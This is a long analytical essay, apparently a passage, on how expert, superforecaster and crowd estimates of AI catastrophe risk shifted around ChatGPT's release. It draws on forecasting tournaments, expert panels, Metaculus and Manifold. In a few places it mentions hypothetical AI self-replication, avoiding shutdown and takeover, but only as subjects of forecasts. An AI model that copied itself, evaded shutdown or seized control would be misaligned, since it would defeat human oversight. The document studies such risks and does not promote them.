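
XPT's 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, made their last changes on 31 October 2022, thirty days before ChatGPT came out. They worked in teams over four stages to refine their own forecasts and the written reasons for them.

The institute could pay people for accurate forecasts about the next few years, but not for forecasts about 2100. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. Participants could also win prizes for good explanations. People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the distant future, so their scores may not be a reason to trust the lower figures. Superforecasters also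 had an advantage in reciprocal scoring because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

The tournament's expert figures of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction cover all causes and come from experts in every field. For AI alone, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the AI experts' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%.

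The AI experts' medians are also fragile because there were few AI experts. Among the 21 who filled in a questionnaire after the tournament, the median forecast of AI extinction had been 2% rather than 3%. XPT's experts were also not typical of their professions. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the tournament report as quoted by a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

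### Four months of argument changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

Karger and his co-authors find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when the date is so distant that they will never be proved wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

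Some participants had more mundane explanations for the lack of movement. One wrote that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of what they had read. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. If they are right, the arguments were never properly considered, and the lack of movement is weak evidence of how firmly people held their views.

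This stability would make XPT's participants unusually good people to ask again when measuring ChatGPT's effect. Someone who has defended an estimate for four months is less likely than a survey respondent to change it at random, so a large change in their answer after 2022 would probably reflect something that happened in the world.

### Who moved in spring 2023

The institute's next project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to find out what evidence would change their minds. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in XPT. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the institute found them mainly through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.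 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous human population would not count.

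| | Sceptics at start | Sceptics at end | Concerned at start | Concerned at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.4% |
| Lowered their estimate | | 4 people | | 6 people |
| Raised their estimate | | 5 people | | 0 people |
| No change of view | | 2 people | | 5 people |

The concerned group's final mean comes from the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list in an appendix. Their summary table has 23.8%. One of the two sceptics in the last row changed a forecast, but only to correct a typing error.

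Ten of the 22 participants (45%) therefore lowered their estimates. This share can't be generalized to other people, because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly and could explain their views. Participants also gave their first answers in April, too late to capture their first reaction to ChatGPT. Anyone it had reassured over the winter would already have given a lower estimate by then.

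All six concerned participants lowered their estimates. If each had decided independently and been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, the chance of all six lowering it would have been 1 in 64. They were not independent, because they had been discussing the subject with each other and with sceptics, but random variation is still a poor explanation, especially as most of them gave reasons.

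| First estimate | Last estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that doesn't immediately kill everyone |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness, which makes a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Less bleak evidence about whether *Homo sapiens* wiped out other human species |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation now seemed likely in the European Union and the United States |
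| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Three of the six pointed to the reactions of politicians and the public. Together they account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell, and one of them accounts for 30. Nobody mentioned that language models had turned out to follow intentions well or to be easier to control than expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably contributed to these revisions by alarming politicians and the public. Whether that is a good reason for a lower estimate depends on governments doing what the participants expected of them in May 2023.

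The participant who went from 65% to 55% now put 10% on an AI takeover that would leave humans alive, at least at first, which fell outside the project's definition. This person had not become more optimistic in any ordinary sense, and might not have lowered their estimate at all if the question had been about extinction or disempowerment.

The sceptics' median estimate rose, but their mean fell because the two with the highest estimates cut them from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%, outweighing a few small increases among the lower estimates. Of those who lowered their estimates, one expected regulation of open-source work to slow AI down, and another had at first deliberately guessed too high. Those who raised theirs mentioned worries about the period when AI would be gaining power over people but not yet be clearly superior, or warnings from people who had helped develop the technology.

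One sceptic raised an estimate without learning anything new about AI. This participant thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. A consistent forecaster can't leave it at that, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Someone at 1% who sees an even chance of being at 2% by 2030, and otherwise of staying at 1%, should already be at

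0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5%.

The eleven sceptics also offer the closest thing to a comparison from before and after ChatGPT's release. In 2022 each had put the chance of AI extinction below 1%, and in April 2023 two of them started at 3% and 1.5%. Those two may not have changed their minds, because the second question also covered a permanent collapse with survivors. The institute presumably still has all eleven pairs of forecasts. Publishing them would show whether ChatGPT had alarmed a group of committed sceptics, but it wouldn't settle how common lowered estimates were, since people below 1% have little room to go down.

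Estimates depended heavily on which outcomes a question covered. Another question in the same project covered a wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being because of AI. The median sceptic put this risk at 7.6%, more than sixty times their figure for existential catastrophe. The median for the concerned group was 35%. The sceptics' estimate of about 0.1% for existential catastrophe, taken alone, therefore makes them seem much more relaxed about AI than they were. Several of them said they considered even a 1% risk high.

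### Forecasters had underestimated AI progress

By 2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and four of those were about AI performance. Three covered scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about the first gold-medal performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

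| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, especially the superforecasters. The superforecasters had predicted that AI would win its first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030. The same people had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general.

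It would be natural for forecasters who learned this to raise their estimates of AI risk, but the institute's report on accuracy doesn't include new answers to the risk questions, and no other published study seems to have asked the original participants those questions again. At least one participant has written that their estimate rose after the tournament, but a single volunteered account doesn't show how the group's estimates changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament report, says the institute hopes to study how people's beliefs about these risks are changing.

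One indirect way to guess what a new round would find is to use a question that 78 superforecasters answered after the tournament. They estimated how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Their median was 1%, while the median of their tournament forecasts for AI extinction was 0.225%. Suppose a superforecaster gave both of these answers and thought nearly all of the risk came from worlds in which such AI arrives by 2070. That would imply about a 22% chance of arrival by then (0.225 / 1). If the test results convinced this person that arrival was certain, their estimate of the extinction risk from AI would more than quadruple, but only to 1%.

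This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two questions, the second of which covered extinction from any cause. It also assumes that faster progress would leave the conditional 1% unchanged. A forecaster might raise that figure too, because society would have less time to prepare, or lower it if the new systems behaved well. Still, the calculation suggests that faster AI progress would not by itself bring superforecasters close to the AI experts' earlier median of 3%.

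The 2023 project supports this. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute measured how much participants expected the answer to each of several dozen questions to change their estimate of existential catastrophe. For the median sceptic, the expected change was zero both for an AI solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2030 and for an AI reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug. If results like those would not change a sceptic's estimate, a gold medal in a contest for school pupils should not either. The institute concluded that progress in many AI capabilities, though constantly discussed, was not the real source of disagreement between the two sides.

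Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. But learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

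The most informative question for sceptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster, if surveyed again in 2030, would put the risk at 5% or higher. For concerned participants, the second most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. Both groups evidently thought they would learn a lot from changes of mind among people they respect. However, posing these questions does not commit anyone to running the surveys.

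The accuracy results don't support either side's view of the risk. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. But those questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so this is a weak test of whether people who foresaw fast AI progress were more worried about AI.

### Catastrophe estimates for slow and rapid progress

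LEAP is better suited to measuring changes over time, because the institute plans to question the same panel for three years. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

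The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Panelists of all opinions agreed in their written comments that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

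Most of them thought a smaller disaster was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Confusing this question with the catastrophe question would make it look as if experts had become far more worried since XPT.

It is tempting to put the new 2% or 10% next to the AI experts' 12% from 2022 and announce a fall. The difficulty is that XPT's question had no scenario attached. Participants had to consider every speed of progress they thought possible, and give more weight to the likelier ones. The matching figure from LEAP would be

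overall risk = *p* × risk if rapid + (1 − *p*) × risk if slow,

where *p* is the probability of rapid progress. This treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, although progress could also be somewhere in between.

The next difficulty is finding *p*. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier figure of 23% for the rapid scenario looks like an obvious candidate, but it is an expected share of panelists, not a probability. The two can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and that everyone would recognise it if it came. If it didn't come, the expert thinks 14% of panelists would still choose "rapid". The expected share is then

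0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 14 ≈ 23%,

more than twice the probability.

There is no good estimate of *p*, so it is better to try several values. The table applies the formula to the medians for each deadline, with the XPT figures at the bottom.

| Assumed probability of rapid progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (slow scenario) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
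| 25% | 0.31% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3% | 6% |
| 100% (rapid scenario) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The middle rows are approximations, because averaging two medians doesn't give the median of people's overall estimates. An example with three hypothetical experts shows this.

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Probability of rapid progress | Overall risk |
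|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 10% | 60% | 6.4% |
| Second expert | 2% | 8% | 20% | 3.2% |
| Third expert | 4% | 30% | 20% | 9.2% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 20% | 6.4% |

The medians for the two scenarios are 2% and 10%, as in LEAP, and the median probability of rapid progress is 20%. Putting those three numbers into the formula gives 3.6%, but the median of the overall estimates is 6.4%.

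The top and bottom of the range are much more reliable. If each expert considers rapid progress at least as dangerous as slow progress, and places the risk from anything in between somewhere between the two, then each expert's overall estimate must lie between their answers for those two scenarios. The median overall estimate must therefore be between 2% and 10%, whatever probabilities the experts give to the scenarios.

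LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a median probability two to ten percentage points lower than XPT's AI experts had. The shorter time to the deadline explains very little of the difference. If the XPT experts' 12% had reflected a steady yearly risk, having three and a half fewer years left would have reduced it only to about 11.5%.

The change in panelists could easily explain the rest. When AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same months of 2022, their medians were almost ten points apart. LEAP's experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. If their estimates are on average closer to superforecasters' than those of XPT's AI experts were, the median would be lower without anyone having revised an estimate. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement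 between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, so the choice of panelists matters a great deal.

The estimates for all causes combined fit this explanation. In the rapid scenario, the median LEAP expert put the chance of any catastrophe by 2100 at 15%, compared with 20% among XPT's experts in 2022. People in XPT who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war, so a panel of calmer people would probably give lower figures for every risk. This is only weak evidence, because AI makes up about two-thirds of the total risk in the rapid scenario, and a lower estimate for AI alone would also reduce the total.

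LEAP and XPT also differed in smaller ways. LEAP's question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, and panelists had different views on how far AI is involved in other dangers. They might disagree, for example, about whether to count a virus that a terrorist designed with a chatbot. XPT's forecasters had also worked on their answers in teams for months before giving their final ones.

The comparison for 2030 could even point to a rise. XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by that date when more than eight years remained. At a steady rate, the chance for the four and a half years left in June 2026 would be about 0.19%. The formula puts LEAP's experts above this if they give rapid progress a probability of more than about 12%. People are bad at distinguishing between such small percentages, but a panel that was less worried overall would probably not give a higher figure.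 Experts may now consider a disaster in the next few years more likely, even if they are less worried about the century as a whole.

### Nine months between two answers

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, probably contains the best public evidence on how individual forecasters' views of AI change. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave, in summer 2025, and compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, so a change in their average can't be due to a change in who answered.

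Panelists estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, not how dangerous it is. They assigned probabilities totaling 100% to the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they assigned.

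The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual revisions went in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level, 11% going down by more than one, and the other 74% staying within a level of their first answer.

Similarly, a tenth of a group could cut their risk estimates substantially while the average rises slightly. Some of the large changes in LEAP are probably random variation, which the published summary doesn't separate from real changes of mind. We also can't assume the same share would change their estimates of catastrophe, because people tend to have firmer opinions about that.

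The upward shift in expected impact doesn't have an obvious implication for risk. AI could reach level 10 by making everyone rich or by killing most of them. If the shift means that panelists now consider rapid progress more likely, it should raise their overall estimates of catastrophe. On LEAP's medians, each ten points added to the probability of rapid progress would add

0.10 × (10 − 2) = 0.8 points

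to the risk by 2100. But that assumes that their estimates for the two scenarios stayed the same, and someone who has become more confident that AI will be powerful may also have become less afraid of it. The scenario estimates come from a single wave, so the panel's answers can't yet show whether this happened.

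## Crowd forecasts on Metaculus and prediction markets

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe since 2018, so their forecasts cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release. In the best-dated figures, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3% in June 2022 to 6% in September 2023. Later, between October 2024 and August 2025, the community prediction that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone dropped from 68% to 22%. Few other published figures fell that far. But a few dozen forecasts could have produced the drop, and it came too late to be a first reaction to ChatGPT.

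### Three questions and one estimate

The forecasts belong to the Ragnarök series, a set of questions that a user called Tamay began in October 2018. Three of them matter here:

- The catastrophe question covers disasters of every kind. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a fall of that size within any five-year period.
- The cause question is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to an AI failure. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, it must result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".
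- The severity question is whether an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will reduce the population by 95% or more.

Multiplying the answers gives the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100:

chance of a catastrophe × chance that AI is the cause × chance that at least 95% die.

The LessWrong overview does the first multiplication with community predictions of 33% and 40%, which gives a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe. The severity question then stood at 50%, so the chance of near-extinction by AI was

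0.33 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 6.6%.

The product of the three probabilities would be exact if they came from one person. On Metaculus it is only approximate, as with LEAP's two scenarios, because the probabilities come from different crowds and the community prediction is a median. In October 2024, 347 people had answered *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, but only 226 had answered the severity question.

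A commenter under Tamay's summary of the series pointed out that more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100. If forecasters answer the cause question with only the first catastrophe in mind, the product leaves out, for example, an AI catastrophe in 2070 that follows a nuclear war in 2040.

### The estimate doubled across ChatGPT's release

Metaculus calculates a second aggregate that gives more weight to users with good track records. In 2021, users had to reach a certain level on the site and spend its virtual currency to see it, which may be why dated values are rare. Tamay published the multiplied figures in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021) and updated them twice. The 2021 column comes from a version of the post that Tamay later replaced. The last two rows are calculations from the published figures.

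| Track-record-weighted estimate, by 2100 | 2021 | 19 June 2022 | 24 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Near-extinction by AI | 1.88% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| All other catastrophes, added up | 10.6% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| AI's share of the total | 27% | 32% | 49% |

The AI figure had fallen by about a quarter before ChatGPT, to not far above the 2.13% that XPT's superforecasters gave that autumn, but then doubled in fifteen months. The total for other causes hardly changed over those months, so forecasters had not simply become more pessimistic about all risks.

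These are the only dated figures for AI risk on Metaculus from before and after ChatGPT's release, and they show an increase in estimated risk. But they show only the net change, and much else happened in those fifteen months.

The unweighted community prediction is much higher than the weighted one, so the two can't go into one series. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses both to calculate the chance of a 95% fall in population by 2100. The result was 12.16% from the community prediction and 3.66% from the weighted one. Comparing a weighted figure from 2022 with a community figure from 2024 would show a large rise in risk, mostly because of the change in method.

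### The community prediction fell after 2024

Metaculus graphs the history of each community prediction, and these graphs are the best source for exact dates. Each saved copy of a page gives a single value, and many copies have no date. Some show recent news headlines, so the copy can't be older than the newest headline. The number of forecasters helps to put copies without headlines in order, since it normally only goes up.

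Other documents record a few older values. A comment under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, apparently from 2023, quotes the severity question at 75%. A collection of estimates by Arepo, Grilo and colleagues (2024) lists the catastrophe question at 36% on 4 March 2024.

| Date | Source | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, if it happens | At least 95% die, if AI is the cause |
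|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Comment under Tamay | 24% | – | – |
| Probably 2023 | Comment on Manifold | – | – | 75% |
| March 2024 | Arepo and colleagues | 36% | – | – |
| September 2024 | Metaculus | – | 35% | 65% |
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 30% | 37% | 68% |
| Probably early 2025 | *Probability of AI-caused disaster* | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| August 2025 | Metaculus | 35% | – | 22% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | 33% | 27% | – |
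| June 2026 | Metaculus | – | 25% | – |

Undated copies, ordered by number of forecasters, fit the same pattern. The cause question had 368 forecasters in September 2024 and 433 in October 2025. In between, it stood at 30% with 384 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) and at 28% with 410 in another Metaculus copy. The severity question stood at 57% with 230 forecasters in one Metaculus copy and at 45% with 241 in another. Another Metaculus copy of the catastrophe question, with slightly fewer forecasters than in August 2025, lists the severity question at 25%.

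Both conditional predictions fell, and the series is consistent enough that the ordering is probably right. The series has no community prediction from before December 2022 for either the cause or the severity question. Its only value from before then is the 24% probability of a catastrophe of any kind, which had risen to 36% by March 2024.

### A smaller share can be a bigger risk

The cause question measures AI's share of the danger, which can fall while the danger from AI grows. Suppose forecasters start with an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 12% chance of some other catastrophe. Ignoring the possibility of both, the total is 20% and AI's share is

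8 / 20 = 40%.

A year later, they are slightly more worried about AI and much more worried about nuclear war and pandemics. They now put AI at 9% and everything else at 21%. AI's share is

9 / 30 = 30%.

The community prediction on the cause question would have dropped by ten points, although the forecasters thought AI more dangerous than before.

Something like this accounts for part of the real fall. In October 2024, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.30 × 0.37 = 11.1%, which left 18.9% for other causes. A year later it was 0.33 × 0.27 = 8.9%, which left 24.1%. If only the risk from other causes had changed, AI's share would have gone from 37% to

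11.1 / (11.1 + 24.1) ≈ 32%.

That is about half of the drop. The rest reflects a fall of about two percentage points in the implied estimate for AI itself, which is small given that the catastrophe question alone had moved from 36% to 30% during 2024. The catastrophe question would have had to rise to 41% for the implied AI risk to stay at 11.1%.

The latest value for the cause question is lower again, at 25% in June 2026. If the catastrophe question was still at 33%, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe was about 8%.

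The severity question is also a share, so it too could fall because people had come to expect more AI disasters of a limited kind, such as an engineered virus that kills a fifth of humanity. But that explanation doesn't work here. In October 2024, the implied chance of near-extinction by AI was

0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 7.5%.

With the severity question at 22%, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have had to be 34% for the implied chance of near-extinction to stay the same. The community prediction for a catastrophe from any cause was only 35%. If AI accounted for 27% of that risk, the implied chance of near-extinction in August 2025 was about 2%, a fall of more than two-thirds.

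### A few dozen forecasts can move the median

Forecasters are split on the severity question. When the community prediction was 45%, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 13% to 86%. Many people evidently think that an AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity would go on to kill the rest, while many others think it almost certainly wouldn't. Because few forecasts fall in between, the median can move from one group's range to the other's when a few people join or change their minds.

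The way Metaculus combines forecasts makes the swing larger, because it keeps each user's latest forecast and gives newer ones more weight. In its published formula, the weight of the *n*th-oldest forecast is proportional to *e*^√*n*. With 241 forecasters, the newest 20 carry about half the total weight. If all 20 were low, they could pull the median down to the sceptical camp's level almost by themselves.

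This weighting is useful because many people answer a question about 2100 once and never return, and without it the community prediction would mostly reflect what they thought years ago. But it also means that a fall in the prediction may reflect the views of whoever visited most recently. The prediction on the severity question fell by 23 points between the copy with 226 forecasters and the copy with 241. The 15 people who joined could account for much of that fall, and low forecasts from newcomers would not show that anyone had lowered an earlier estimate.

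Some of the change could also come from existing users revising their forecasts, since revisions don't affect the number of forecasters. Metaculus presumably stores each user's past forecasts, so it could count how many people lowered theirs. That would be one of the few direct counts of downward revisions with hundreds of participants.

Forecasts on other Metaculus questions didn't fall along with the forecast on the severity question. The community prediction for *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) was 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. The LessWrong overview gives the same figure several months earlier, when the Ragnarök questions still implied 6.6% for near-extinction. The levels can differ because the population falling below 5,000 is much less likely than it falling by 95%. But if the crowd had become much less worried about AI killing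 nearly everyone, the 2% figure should probably have fallen too, although a median that low has little room to move, especially if people answer in whole percentages.

The site's most popular extinction question, which covers all causes, also shows no clear trend. In October 2025, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) had about 1,800 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%. Other values include 1.4% in the comment from about 2023, 2% in March 2024, 1% in Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, with 1,285 forecasters, and 0.3% in the Effective Altruism Forum post. Comparing only two of these values could suggest either a sevenfold rise or a sevenfold fall.

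The 1% forecast for extinction from all causes is lower than the 2% forecast for AI alone reducing humanity to under 5,000 people. Both could be right if a few thousand survivors would usually recover, but the LessWrong overview cites a review which found that a species typically needs at least 4,169 individuals to survive in the wild. A more likely explanation for the gap is that different people answered the two questions. A small crowd's median can also hide high estimates. In October 2024, 70 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%.

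Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) may provide a useful baseline because it opened on 8 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. In a later copy of the page, the predicted risk was 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029. The early part of the graph would show whether people who answered before ChatGPT's release predicted a higher or lower risk for the same arrival dates.

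### Nobody collects a reward for predicting extinction

Metaculus gives users points for accuracy, but the Ragnarök questions won't resolve until around 2100. A user once joked that the best strategy on an extinction question is to enter the lowest possible probability, because that forecast earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't.

The severity question shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a forecaster really believes there is a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. She gives herself a 3% chance of surviving that outcome and a 60% chance of surviving a smaller catastrophe. If she cares only about points she lives to enjoy, her best forecast is

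(0.5 × 0.03) / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 5%.

She would enter 5% while believing 50%.

Few people are likely to do this on purpose. Pablo, a commenter on Tamay's post, put the chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that they will still care at 15%. Together, these give a chance of about one in 10,000. A reward that unlikely shouldn't outweigh even a slight wish to be accurate. Pablo conceded that the joke applies more to questions with nearer deadlines.

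The more serious problem is that nothing rewards careful work on these questions. Forecasters get no feedback for decades, and the cause and severity questions can be scored only if a catastrophe happens. Weak incentives also make the crowd's estimates easier to sway. According to the post that compares the two aggregates, Linch, another forecaster in that discussion, later said that one of their own comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%.

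Poor incentives could explain why Metaculus users put the chance of extinction at only 1%. But the incentives were as bad in 2022 as in 2025, so they don't explain a fall in the estimate unless newer users respond to them differently.

### Prices on Manifold

Manifold is a site where people trade on future events with play money called mana. A "yes" share pays 100 units if the event happens, so people often treat a price of 13 as a 13% probability. This reasoning fails for human extinction because traders can't collect a payout if everyone is dead.

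If a trader believes there is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, a "yes" share that pays 100 should be worth 20 to them. But the share pays out only if the trader is dead, so even if it costs 5, they can profit only by selling it at a higher price first. A "no" share costs 95 and pays 100 if humanity survives, when the trader can spend the money. Worried traders therefore have little reason to buy "yes" shares, while others have a reason to sell them, and the price ends up below the probability that traders believe is right.

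Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI very likely, tried to get around the lack of a reward for correctly predicting extinction by creating a market that closes in 2027. Traders can profit if the price moves in their favour before then. The LessWrong overview found a 13% probability of extinction before 2030 in this market, compared with 5% in an ordinary market on nearly the same event. The gap suggests that the missing reward lowers prices a lot, but it could also mean that people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market.

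For distant deadlines, the price can be too high or too low. If the price for extinction before 2100 is 14, a "no" share costs 86 and pays 100 after more than seventy years, a gain of about 0.2% a year. Hardly anyone will tie up mana for that, so a price that is too high can stay too high. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that such prices behave more like opinion polls, and a commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls some of them "mana-weighted polls".

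The prices seem to reflect inattention. In the LessWrong overview, the markets for extinction by AI before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced between 12% and 13%. The overview attributes this to traders seeing little danger between 2060 and 2150. It seems more likely that nobody thought pushing the prices apart was worth the trouble.

The little dated evidence available doesn't show a fall. *Manifold Creator*, a listing of James Dillard's markets, shows his market on extinction by AI before 2100 at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. That is slightly above the 12–13% from the overview, while the Metaculus cause question fell from 40% to 25% over the same period. Neither market figure is from before ChatGPT, so they can't show how traders reacted to it.

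Scrooge McDuck proposes markets on smaller AI disasters instead, because most traders would survive to collect. Falling prices on those markets would be better evidence that people had become less worried, provided that enough people traded. At the time of the LessWrong overview, the busiest market in Scrooge McDuck's series had 28 traders. Prices in the series implied a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 but a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000, which is inconsistent because the first outcome includes the second.

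## Named people who lowered or raised their estimates

Since late 2022, at least two named people have clearly lowered their estimates of AI risk, and at least three have clearly raised theirs. Only one of the two who lowered their estimates did so mainly because of how language models behave, and he cites models from 2025, not ChatGPT.

### A rule for counting

A revision counts if the same person made two dated statements about the same outcome, and the second gives a different number or plainly says that the risk has gone up or down. Each person counts once, in the direction of their overall change. It is important to search equally hard for rises and falls, because someone who looks only for people who became less worried will find some and could mistake a handful of cases for a trend.

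People who have always given a low estimate haven't revised it. Liron Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, interviews Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". That is lower than any estimate in the table below, but only a single estimate. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been replaced with silicon by 2050, an outcome many people would call doom.

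A single high estimate doesn't show that someone revised it upward either. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years, but he might have said 5% or 30% in 2022. The same is true of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He considers 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio became prominent critics of AI in 2023. They had probably become more worried, but their decision to speak out doesn't show what their earlier estimates were.

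### Two people who lowered their estimates

Before the XPT results came out in 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. In his post about the results, he considered how far to defer to the tournament's much lower forecasts and lowered his estimate to 20–25%, which he joked was as low as his intuition would go.

His reason was other people's forecasts, not the behaviour of language models. He thought that recent events might justify slightly higher forecasts than XPT's, because Metaculus users had raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since summer 2022. (That is a steeper rise than in the weighted figures that Tamay published.)

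Alexander's more recent numbers are easy to misread. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass "the point of no return" will want to eliminate humanity. He defines this as the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping such an AI. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that they, or a disaster along the way, will permanently limit its potential in some other way, for example under a regime with terrible values. Together, this makes

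0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%.

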